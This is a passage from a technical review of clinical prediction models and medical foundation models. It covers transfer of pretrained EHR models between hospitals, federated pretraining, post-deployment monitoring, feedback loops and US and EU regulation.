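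The researchers also trained the same kind of network directly on each outcome, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of using a neural network. The pretrained version did as well or better, except in calibration for long stays and deaths in 2017–2021. Calibration results were mixed overall, which an out-of-date classifier intercept could explain.

Larger pretraining sets, up to 1.8 million patients, gave better results in 2020–2021. But the largest sets also included records up to 2019, while the smallest stopped in 2012. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from newer data.

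### One Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023; journal version 2024), Guo, Fries and colleagues studied whether other hospitals could use a model that Stanford had already pretrained. The model has 141 million parameters and was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients to predict the next event in a record. The team tested it on 37,960 inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, whose median age was 7, and on 44,055 adult inpatients from MIMIC-IV in Boston. The eight outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and five abnormal laboratory results.

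At each hospital, the researchers fitted the small classifiers on local outcomes, so this study tests domain adaptation, unlike the test across years. They used the Stanford network first as published, then after *continued pretraining*, in which the network keeps learning to predict the next event from the new hospital's records. The comparison model was a set of boosted trees trained on all the local data. The table gives AUROCs for five of the outcomes at SickKids.

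| Outcome at SickKids | Cases | Local boosted trees | Stanford network as published | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 6,115 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.839 |
| Readmission | 2,275 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.804 |
| Severe anaemia | 1,073 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| Death in hospital | 216 | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Very low sodium | 92 | 0.783 | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| Average of all eight | | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |

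In Boston the averages were 0.807, 0.828 and 0.848. Only the network with continued pretraining was significantly better than the trees at either hospital, although both versions were better calibrated.

Pretraining helped most with rare outcomes, where the tree models had few cases to learn from. For long stays, the most common outcome, the tree models were best. The average gain also depends heavily on very low sodium, which accounts for almost half of the gain at SickKids. That outcome had only 92 cases in total, so the test set would have held about 14. Without it, the average gain after continued pretraining is about 0.03.

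The researchers then cut the number of labelled patients to between 2 and 1,024, half of them with the outcome where there were enough cases. On average, the published network beat the trees by 13%, and the network with continued pretraining beat them by 19%. With 128 labelled patients, the network with continued pretraining matched trees trained on all the data.

A hospital starting from nothing would need data on more than 128 patients, because half of the 128 must have had the outcome, and at SickKids it takes about 11,000 admissions to observe 64 deaths. The method therefore helps more where outcomes are common but take a lot of work to label, for example because someone must read the notes. The team also tuned the classifiers on full-size validation sets.

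Continued pretraining needs no outcome labels, but it does need many patient records. It matched a network pretrained from scratch on all the local data when it used 10% of the training patients at SickKids or 40% in Boston, roughly 100,000 patients in each case. A smaller hospital would have to use the published network as it is, or continue pretraining on its own records for whatever gain they allow.

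### Events outside the vocabulary

The Stanford network has a fixed vocabulary of 65,536 codes and skips any code outside it, so it processed 51% fewer events at SickKids than a network pretrained there, and 31% fewer in Boston. This is a milder form of what happened when Boston's new record software stored heart rates in an unfamiliar column.

The loss can be much larger if each vocabulary entry combines a test with its result, such as "potassium, top tenth". In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network of this type at SickKids and applied it in Boston. The network had to drop 69% of the events, even though both hospitals' data used the OMOP vocabulary.

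Their alternative, PORTER, uses the event's description instead of its code. A language model that stays frozen throughout turns a phrase such as "Measurement: potassium" into a list of numbers t, and similar phrases get similar lists. PORTER handles the result of the test separately, by its position in the normal range, where 0 is the lower limit and 1 the upper. If the normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a reading of 6.5 has position 2. A small network converts the position into a scale γ and a shift β, and the event enters the main network as

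h = (1 + γ) · t + β

with the multiplication done entry by entry. An event without a number has γ = β = 0, which leaves only the description. The main network then learns to predict the next event in the usual way.

The researchers ran three tests, again fitting the final classifiers on outcomes from the site where the model was used. The middle column of the table isolates the effect of vocabulary better than any other test in the literature on these models, because it uses the same SickKids patients and outcomes but takes event names from the hospital's own system instead of OMOP. The two sets of names had only two descriptions in common. The figures are average AUROCs.

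| Network | SickKids, OMOP names | SickKids, the hospital's own names | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained at SickKids | 0.884 | Cannot run | 0.810 |
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random numbers in place of t | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the same data and names as the test | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

PORTER scored 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a network pretrained on the new names and 0.780 for a version with random numbers, which contain no information about what the names mean. The descriptions therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between 0.780 and 0.873. This is more informative than PORTER's percentage of 0.873, which the paper emphasises, because PORTER reached 97.1% and the version with random numbers already reached 89%.

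In Boston, PORTER did better than the fixed-vocabulary network on 31 of 36 outcomes but closed only about a third of the gap between that network and one pretrained in Boston. The fixed-vocabulary network was only 0.013 behind PORTER despite losing most of the events. Patient records are repetitive, so the remaining events and classifiers fitted on Boston outcomes were evidently enough for most of the predictions. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the move from children in Toronto to adults in Boston, a difference that translating names cannot remove.

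Other researchers convert patient data into text. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a language model summarise each patient's intensive care data, then turn the summary into numbers for a predictor, aiming to move that predictor between hospitals with little or no retraining. The PORTER team tested a related method that lists a patient's history in a structured document. The method's average AUROC at SickKids was 0.863, against PORTER's 0.884. It also needed 329 times as much computation as PORTER over 74 outcomes, because it had to process every patient again for each outcome.

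### Pretraining on intensive care data

The largest attempt for intensive care is ICareFM. Burger, Chopard and colleagues previewed it in August 2025 and described it in full in April 2026, in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They combined 650,000 stays from the United States, several European countries and China, with more than a billion measurements.

ICareFM learns to predict the time until an event occurs, rather than the next entry in a patient's record. This suits intensive care, where staff take measurements at irregular intervals. It also allows the model to predict outcomes that were not training targets. For example, doctors define kidney injury partly by a rise in creatinine, so a model that forecasts when creatinine will pass a given level can in principle estimate the risk without any kidney injury labels. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that ICareFM outperformed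 conventional models and other recent foundation models, and could make predictions for unseen hospitals and new outcomes.

Londschien, whose team found that a local model would need several thousand patients to match ICareFM, also helped develop ICareFM. Another developer, Moritz Fuchs, gave a talk in August 2026 about testing the model on records from the Robert Bosch hospital in Germany. CAIM (2026), a centre for medical AI in Vienna, announced this as a test of whether the model can work across hospitals and outcomes without retraining.

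Smaller projects also found that pretraining helps most where data are scarce. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, pretrained a network on pooled intensive care databases, then trained it further on a different database to predict death. It outperformed models without pretraining by the widest margin when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pretrained a model on 57,726 stays from Boston alone and report large improvements in eICU and at the Swiss hospital after a little further training. Even with pretraining, some outcomes remained hard to predict. In Boston the AUROC was 0.932 for death in intensive care but only 0.675 for readmission.

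*SLICES* (2026), a benchmark of pretraining methods for intensive care, compared pretraining on the other database, pretraining on the hospital's own database, and no pretraining. The figures are AUPRCs for a method that trains the network to fill in hidden parts of a record.

| Place of use and outcome | No pretraining | Pretrained on the other database | Pretrained on the same database |
|---|---|---|---|
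| eICU, death in hospital | 0.474 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| eICU, kidney injury | 0.554 | 0.532 | 0.519 |
| Boston, death in hospital | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.579 |

Pretraining on outside records helped predict death almost as much as pretraining on local ones, but neither helped much. For kidney injury in eICU, both made the model worse. These networks learned from the full set of local outcomes, which leaves less for pretraining to add.

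All these results come from past records. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026), a commentary in *Critical Care Medicine*, points out that researchers have published hundreds of machine learning models for intensive care, but only a handful have reached the bedside and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials.

### From Taiwan to Boston

The widest move between health systems is in Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, which used insurance records of 3.99 million people in Taiwan from 1996 to 2013. The pretraining differs from that of the models above because it uses outcomes. Zhang trained a separate network for each outcome, so that patients who would go on to have it received similar summaries. If hᵢ is the summary of such a patient and hₚ that of another, training minimises

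−ln [ exp(hᵢ · hₚ / τ) / Σ exp(hᵢ · hₐ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other patients in the batch and τ is a constant, 0.07. The loss is small when the two patients are much more alike than either is to the rest. The usual version of this method also draws together the patients without the outcome. Zhang left that part out, because people who do not die may have little else in common.

Zhang then trained each network further on MIMIC-IV patients and their outcomes. The table compares the resulting AUPRCs with those from pretraining on the Boston patients themselves and from no pretraining.

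| Outcome in Boston | No pretraining | Pretrained in Taiwan | Pretrained in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.4127 | 0.4195 | 0.4205 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on the Taiwanese records gave about three quarters of the gain from local pretraining for predicting death, and about two thirds for long stays. The near tie for readmission is less impressive because even local pretraining added only 0.008.

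The outcome definitions also limit what a hospital could do with these models. Zhang included a stay in the readmission data only if the patient later returned, so the model estimates how soon a returning patient will come back, but at discharge nobody knows which patients will return. A death counted only if it happened during the patient's next hospital stay, which leaves out people who died at home.

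The Taiwanese networks were also tested on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records. With labelled data from 16 patients who developed a disease and 16 who did not, they beat the best published results for all five diseases tested, including heart attack (AUPRC 0.153 against 0.118). They did much worse than the published results at predicting admission to intensive care, with an AUPRC of 0.138 against 0.324 when all the labelled data were available. Zhang's explanation, like the one for the children's models in the previous section, is that the biology of a disease transfers better than local decisions about beds. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because the Taiwanese networks had already learned from many outcomes in Taiwan and one of the published models had been pretrained at Stanford itself.

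Pretraining on British records also helped in Boston. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* used 40% of 21,767 Boston patients with heart failure for local training and the other 60% for testing. After local training, the British network had a C-index of 0.802. Its C-index and calibration were better than those of the British network without local training and a network trained only in Boston.

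### Pretraining together without sharing records

Hospitals often cannot send their records to a central database. *Federated learning* lets them train a shared model anyway. Each hospital trains its own copy of the network on its own patients and sends only the network's weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. With θ_k for the weights from hospital k, the usual average is

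θ = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

where n_k is the hospital's number of patients and n is the total.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, using data from the University of Chicago's hospital (22,000 patients), Northwestern Medicine (65,756) and the Boston hospital (34,495). If the averages were weighted by size, Northwestern would count for just over half of each one. Clinical experts had already translated all three sets of records into a common format. The networks learned to predict the next event, and logistic regressions used the networks' summaries to predict 12 outcomes after the first day in hospital, including death and the start of mechanical ventilation.

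Before combining hospitals, the team measured how well a network pretrained at one of them worked at the others. The average AUROC fell by 0.025, from 0.810 to 0.785. For LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, it fell by 0.079, from 0.793 to 0.715. The comparison may favour the pretrained networks, because the researchers appear to have refitted the logistic regressions on each hospital's own outcomes, while the transferred trees received no local data. If so, a fairer comparison is with trees trained at the hospital itself, which scored 0.793, slightly above the transferred network's 0.785.

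Federated training with simple averaging came close to training on pooled records, with AUROCs 0.011 to 0.024 lower. Five to ten rounds were enough. FedAdam, a more elaborate way of combining the weights, was worse by at least 0.13.

The extra data helped little. Even with all the records in one place, the best network's average AUROC rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. The best federated method changed AUROC by between −0.008 and +0.001 compared with purely local pretraining. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies more in using records from dissimilar hospitals than in combining the weights. They suggest giving more influence to hospitals that resemble the one where the model will run, or training networks to represent the patient's state of health instead of the hospital's routine.

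Shared pretraining was most useful to hospitals with few records. A network from the other two health systems generally did better than a local one until the local hospital had about 3,000 training patients, though this threshold varied by hospital and measure. The 3,000 figure is within the range Londschien and colleagues found for most of their core databases.

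## Testing and updating models after hospitals adopt them

A hospital that adopts a model has to test whether it works on local patients and keeps working, however developers trained it. Researchers disagree about how much this testing can achieve. Some hold that no model is valid everywhere, so each hospital should test its models before use and keep testing them. Others hold that developers must make models robust beforehand, because a failing model can harm patients before anyone notices, and small hospitals see too few cases to detect the failure quickly.

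### The case for testing at every hospital

*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the case for local models with an invented example. Specialist hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a highly contagious diarrhoeal infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Rural hospital B adopts the model with poor results because it lacks hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to give up the model, and say hospital B can copy the method and train a model on its own records. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care similarly proposes, in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), that hospitals share recipes for building local models.

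Van Calster and colleagues show that one successful test is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. They cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, the AUROC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. The next hospital to use the model might therefore see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many. They also question journals that demand one external validation of every new model, since this may encourage researchers to report a single favourable site.

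In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode. The hospital uses data from the silent period to adjust the model and repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

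### The case for robustness beforehand

The opposing view underlies the causal methods of Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, which remove unstable relationships before anyone uses the model. The strongest argument for this view is that a hospital may have too few cases to test a model promptly. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them has 60 cases a year and would need 20 to 40 months to collect enough. By then its patients or care may have changed.

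Testing models locally is hardest where data are scarce, so if every hospital has to do its own testing, data-poor regions will be the last to have a tested model. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that leaving these regions out of machine learning may deepen global health inequity.

Some models perform reasonably well in new hospitals without local data. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* tested a simple score for predicting death in intensive care on patients admitted in 2023. Across seven national or regional registries that recorded deaths in hospital, the score's pooled AUROC was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.80). Calibration varied between registries, so a hospital would still need local outcome data before relying on the predicted risks.

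Supporters of local testing can argue that a silent test exposes no patient to a bad score, and that correcting a model's intercept takes far fewer cases than training a new model. They can also point out that algorithms meant to make models robust in advance have rarely done better than ordinary pooled training on hospital data. Their opponents' strongest objection is that silent testing ends when the alerts go live. By the time a later change affects the model, staff already trust it, and the hospital finds out only after the model has misjudged enough patients to make the error visible.

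The two positions overlap in practice. Futoma and colleagues accept that data from many hospitals can make a model more general, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models at several sites and even adding hospital type as an input. The remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly a hospital can detect a failure, which depends on what it monitors.

### Watching inputs, predictions and outcomes

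Monitoring usually relies on control charts, a method from factory quality control. Staff regularly calculate a figure, such as the share of patients with a missing lactate result, and set limits that it would rarely cross by chance. When the figure crosses a limit, an alarm prompts them to investigate.

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs by comparing this week's records with the training data as soon as they arrive. This would catch a renamed heart rate column within hours. It can't catch a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it also produces alarms about harmless changes. In the eICU study by Singh and colleagues, the size of the difference in patient data was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy. Some important differences don't appear in the records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study,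 points out that a hospital may come to use a model mainly on a group for which it works badly, while recording nothing that identifies the group.

**Predictions.** The hospital can also track the average predicted risk or the share of patients above the alert threshold. This is just as fast, and it is largely unaffected by changes in inputs that the model hardly uses. But a rise in predicted risk may mean that the patients are sicker or that the model is wrong. It was unclear which explained the rise in Michigan's sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19. Predictions alone also would not have revealed that the veterans' hospital models were overestimating the risk of kidney injury.

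A hospital can check directly whether a model's predictions are right only by comparing them with outcomes, which arrive late. For a readmission model, the hospital has to wait 30 days and then finish its records. For the English heart failure models, the wait was five years. Even when outcomes arrive promptly, there may be too few of them to judge the model.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and its model predicts 60 deaths. The monthly count has a standard deviation of about 7.5 from chance alone, so the hospital sets its limits three standard deviations away, at about 38 and 82. Care then improves and deaths fall to 48 a month, so the model now predicts 25% too many. Each monthly count has only about a 6% chance of crossing the lower limit. A chart that adds up the shortfall from month to month detects the change sooner. The shortfall grows by 12 deaths a month, while chance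 variation grows only with the square root of the number of months, so on average the total passes three standard deviations in the fourth month. At a hospital with 100 admissions a month, the same chart would take about three years.

### Shift detection in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitoring a model's predictions could replace waiting for outcomes. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards in Toronto between 2010 and August 2020. Each day, a neural network used 91 features, such as laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

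Their detector runs data from earlier and more recent patients through the network and compares the two sets of outputs using MMD, a measure of distance between distributions that some domain generalisation algorithms use as a penalty. It reports a shift if the distance is larger than chance would produce. Comparing network outputs with MMD worked best in tests with artificial shifts. To estimate when a change happened, the researchers applied the detector to a moving window of 14 days.

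The detector responded to changes in medical testing as well as in patients. At one hospital, it found shifts when staff changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). The paper reports that the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, though it gives conflicting dates for the changes in ordering. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test. That change may have been harmless to this model, or the detector may have missed it.

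The length of the window also mattered, because longer periods can average out a short disruption. The researchers found no overall shift when they compared the pandemic period with earlier data, but with the 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated daily use from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates on a fixed timetable. In the best version, updates came 120 days apart and used the latest 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording deaths. Training for longer made the network overfit the new patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

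The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The figure may be a misprint. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would overstate it.

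The study is also relevant to the dispute over local data. Models trained at teaching hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at teaching hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 for both types. Training on community hospitals alone raised it slightly more for community hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more community data to the adjustment step made the model worse for teaching hospitals. Training on more hospitals therefore helps only up to a point, and training on similar hospitals may help more.

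Retraining on a fixed schedule can be enough where outcomes are known quickly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need a bed. Over six years, its average AUROC was 0.875 without updates, 0.893 with retraining every half-year and 0.892 with retraining every quarter, so quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly. Monitoring AUROC alone is not enough, because it can miss errors that matter to the hospital. Without updates, the model's AUROC was higher than the 0.860 it had reached in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

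### An intensive care model at 12 centres

ELDER-ICU predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients aged 65 or over. In *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the model at 12 centres in four countries and compared three ways of updating it: recalibration, further training of the existing model on local data, and complete retraining.

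| Place | AUROC of the original model | Gain from retraining | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Austria | 0.804 to 0.864 | | |
| South Korea | 0.753 | 0.066 | 0.819 |
| China | 0.698 | 0.076 | 0.774 |

Further training of the existing model helped at most centres. Recalibration, by Platt scaling or isotonic regression, improved the predicted risks across the study. Platt scaling corrects the intercept and slope. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct predictions that are too high at some levels of risk and too low at others.

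Retraining brought the South Korean result within the range for the United States and Austria. In China, the retrained model still performed below that range, so part of the difference probably came from patients who were harder to rank or from the available data, and adaptation would not remove that part.

Differences in treatment decisions may explain some of the performance that retraining recovered. Futoma and colleagues point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a mortality model partly predicts that decision. One of ELDER-ICU's ten strongest predictors is code status, the instruction on whether staff should try to resuscitate the patient. Doctors and families may use these instructions differently in Boston and Beijing, so the same entry may mean different things. This is a guess, because the study compared ways of updating the model and did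 not isolate the causes of its decline.

### When a model changes its own data

When staff act on a model's predictions, outcomes no longer show how accurate those predictions were, which can mislead both monitoring and retraining. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death without treatment, and any predicted risk above 30% triggers a treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients die instead of 40, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it to the new data, similar patients next year get a predicted risk of 20%, which is too low to trigger the treatment, and 40 of every 100 die.

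In the veterans' hospitals, lowering the predictions was the right response to falling rates of kidney injury if the improvement came from care that patients would receive even without the model. Here it is the wrong response, although the data look the same, and a hospital can tell the two cases apart only if it knows whether staff acted because of the model.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this as a model becoming the victim of its own success. They also describe the reverse, a prediction that makes itself true. In their example, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant, so they do not receive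 ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. Better ECMO equipment might have saved some of them, but the hospital's data can never show this because none of them received ECMO.

A model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it helps patients. The ECMO model ranks patients well because the hospital withholds treatment from those predicted to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when a model can be both accurate and harmful, and finds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients can be a sign that using it has helped them.

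*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated the use of prediction models on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often clinicians followed the model and how well their treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining on data that its own use had altered. A mortality model built after the hospital had introduced a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how clinicians behave, which no hospital knows in advance, so they do not predict the loss at a particular hospital.

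Scotland's health service has a score for the risk of emergency admission, which family doctors can see and act on. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of the score and notes that the third may have changed the admissions that the fourth was trained on.

### Estimating what would have happened

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use a readmission model to show how clinicians' responses to predictions can distort estimates of a model's accuracy. A clinician sees the predicted risk and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The hospital wants to know how many flagged patients would be readmitted without the appointment, but it observes only how many were readmitted after the clinician's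 decision. If clinicians mostly book appointments for flagged patients, the share of correct alarms looks too low. For patients classed as low-risk, the model's predictions look better than they are.

One correction is to weight the patients who did not receive the intervention. Let eᵢ be the probability that patient i gets an appointment, given the recorded features, and yᵢ be 1 if the patient returned and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of flagged patients who would return without an appointment is

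(1/n) · Σ yᵢ / (1 − eᵢ), summed over the flagged patients without an appointment

where n is the number of all flagged patients. If clinicians book appointments for 80 of 100 flagged patients and 8 of the other 20 return, each of the 8 counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 patients, and the estimate is 40%. The method fails if clinicians book an appointment for every flagged patient, since nobody is left to weight. It is also biased if they skip the appointment for patients who seem well for reasons that the record does not contain.

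A hospital could avoid that bias by randomly choosing which patients get the appointment, but few would accept this for a treatment that prevents deaths. Balcarcel and colleagues instead suggest trials that randomise whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not, though these are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the end. They also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, which ideally need data from randomised trials. At a minimum, hospitals need to record when a prediction influenced a decision. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the simulation's researchers advise this.

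Hospitals also have to decide what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues compare three rules:

- The share of correct predictions stays above a threshold for all patients together.
- It stays above a threshold in each of several chosen groups.
- No kind of patient receives a prediction much more extreme than the true risk.

The last rule is the strictest and can detect a change soonest, but it may raise an alarm over a very small group or a fault the model had from the start.

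### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from that category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version issued 29 January 2026) explains which software the agency considers excluded. Broadly, software can be excluded if it gives a professional information and options about a patient without issuing a directive or replacing the professional's judgement.

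The FDA generally still treats software that makes urgent predictions as a medical device. Under its 2026 guidance, predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a device function, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, and CITI Program lists sepsis alerts as another example. Estimating readmission risk at discharge is less urgent, so whether the software counts as a device depends more on how it presents the estimate.

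Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it does, so a hospital-built model could count as one too. But FDA's review starts when a manufacturer applies to market a product, and a hospital that uses its own model only on its own patients normally does not apply.

The main guidance for vendors on updating models is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The vendor describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If FDA accepts the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a vendor could plan to refit its model to each hospital's records and release only versions that pass a stated test. The guidance is not binding, and it does not require hospitals to monitor anything.

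The FDA offers less guidance on detecting failures after release. On 30 September 2025, it asked for public comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* finds that American and European regulators stress monitoring but do not specify methods for detecting a decline in performance.

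Since January 2025, the US health department has required makers of certified health record software to give users details of the predictive models they supply, including how the models were tested. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. For models that hospitals build or buy elsewhere, the software only has to provide a place to record the same details. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it.

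The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. This covers most commercial software that guides diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, keep records of how the system operates and monitor it after sale, and hospitals will have to supervise its use. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year. EU device law exempts hospitals from the independent assessment, under certain conditions, when they build a device for their own use, so most hospital-built models probably fall outside the high-risk category.

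### How many hospitals test their models

Few binding rules require hospitals to monitor their models, so practice depends on what each hospital can afford. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals reported their own practices, and one that checked once before launch would be counted the same as one that monitored continuously.

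Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* similarly reports that many health systems lack the staff and equipment for routine monitoring. Independent hospitals with the least money are therefore the most likely to use a vendor's model without testing it, and many of them also have too few patients to detect a fault from outcomes alone.
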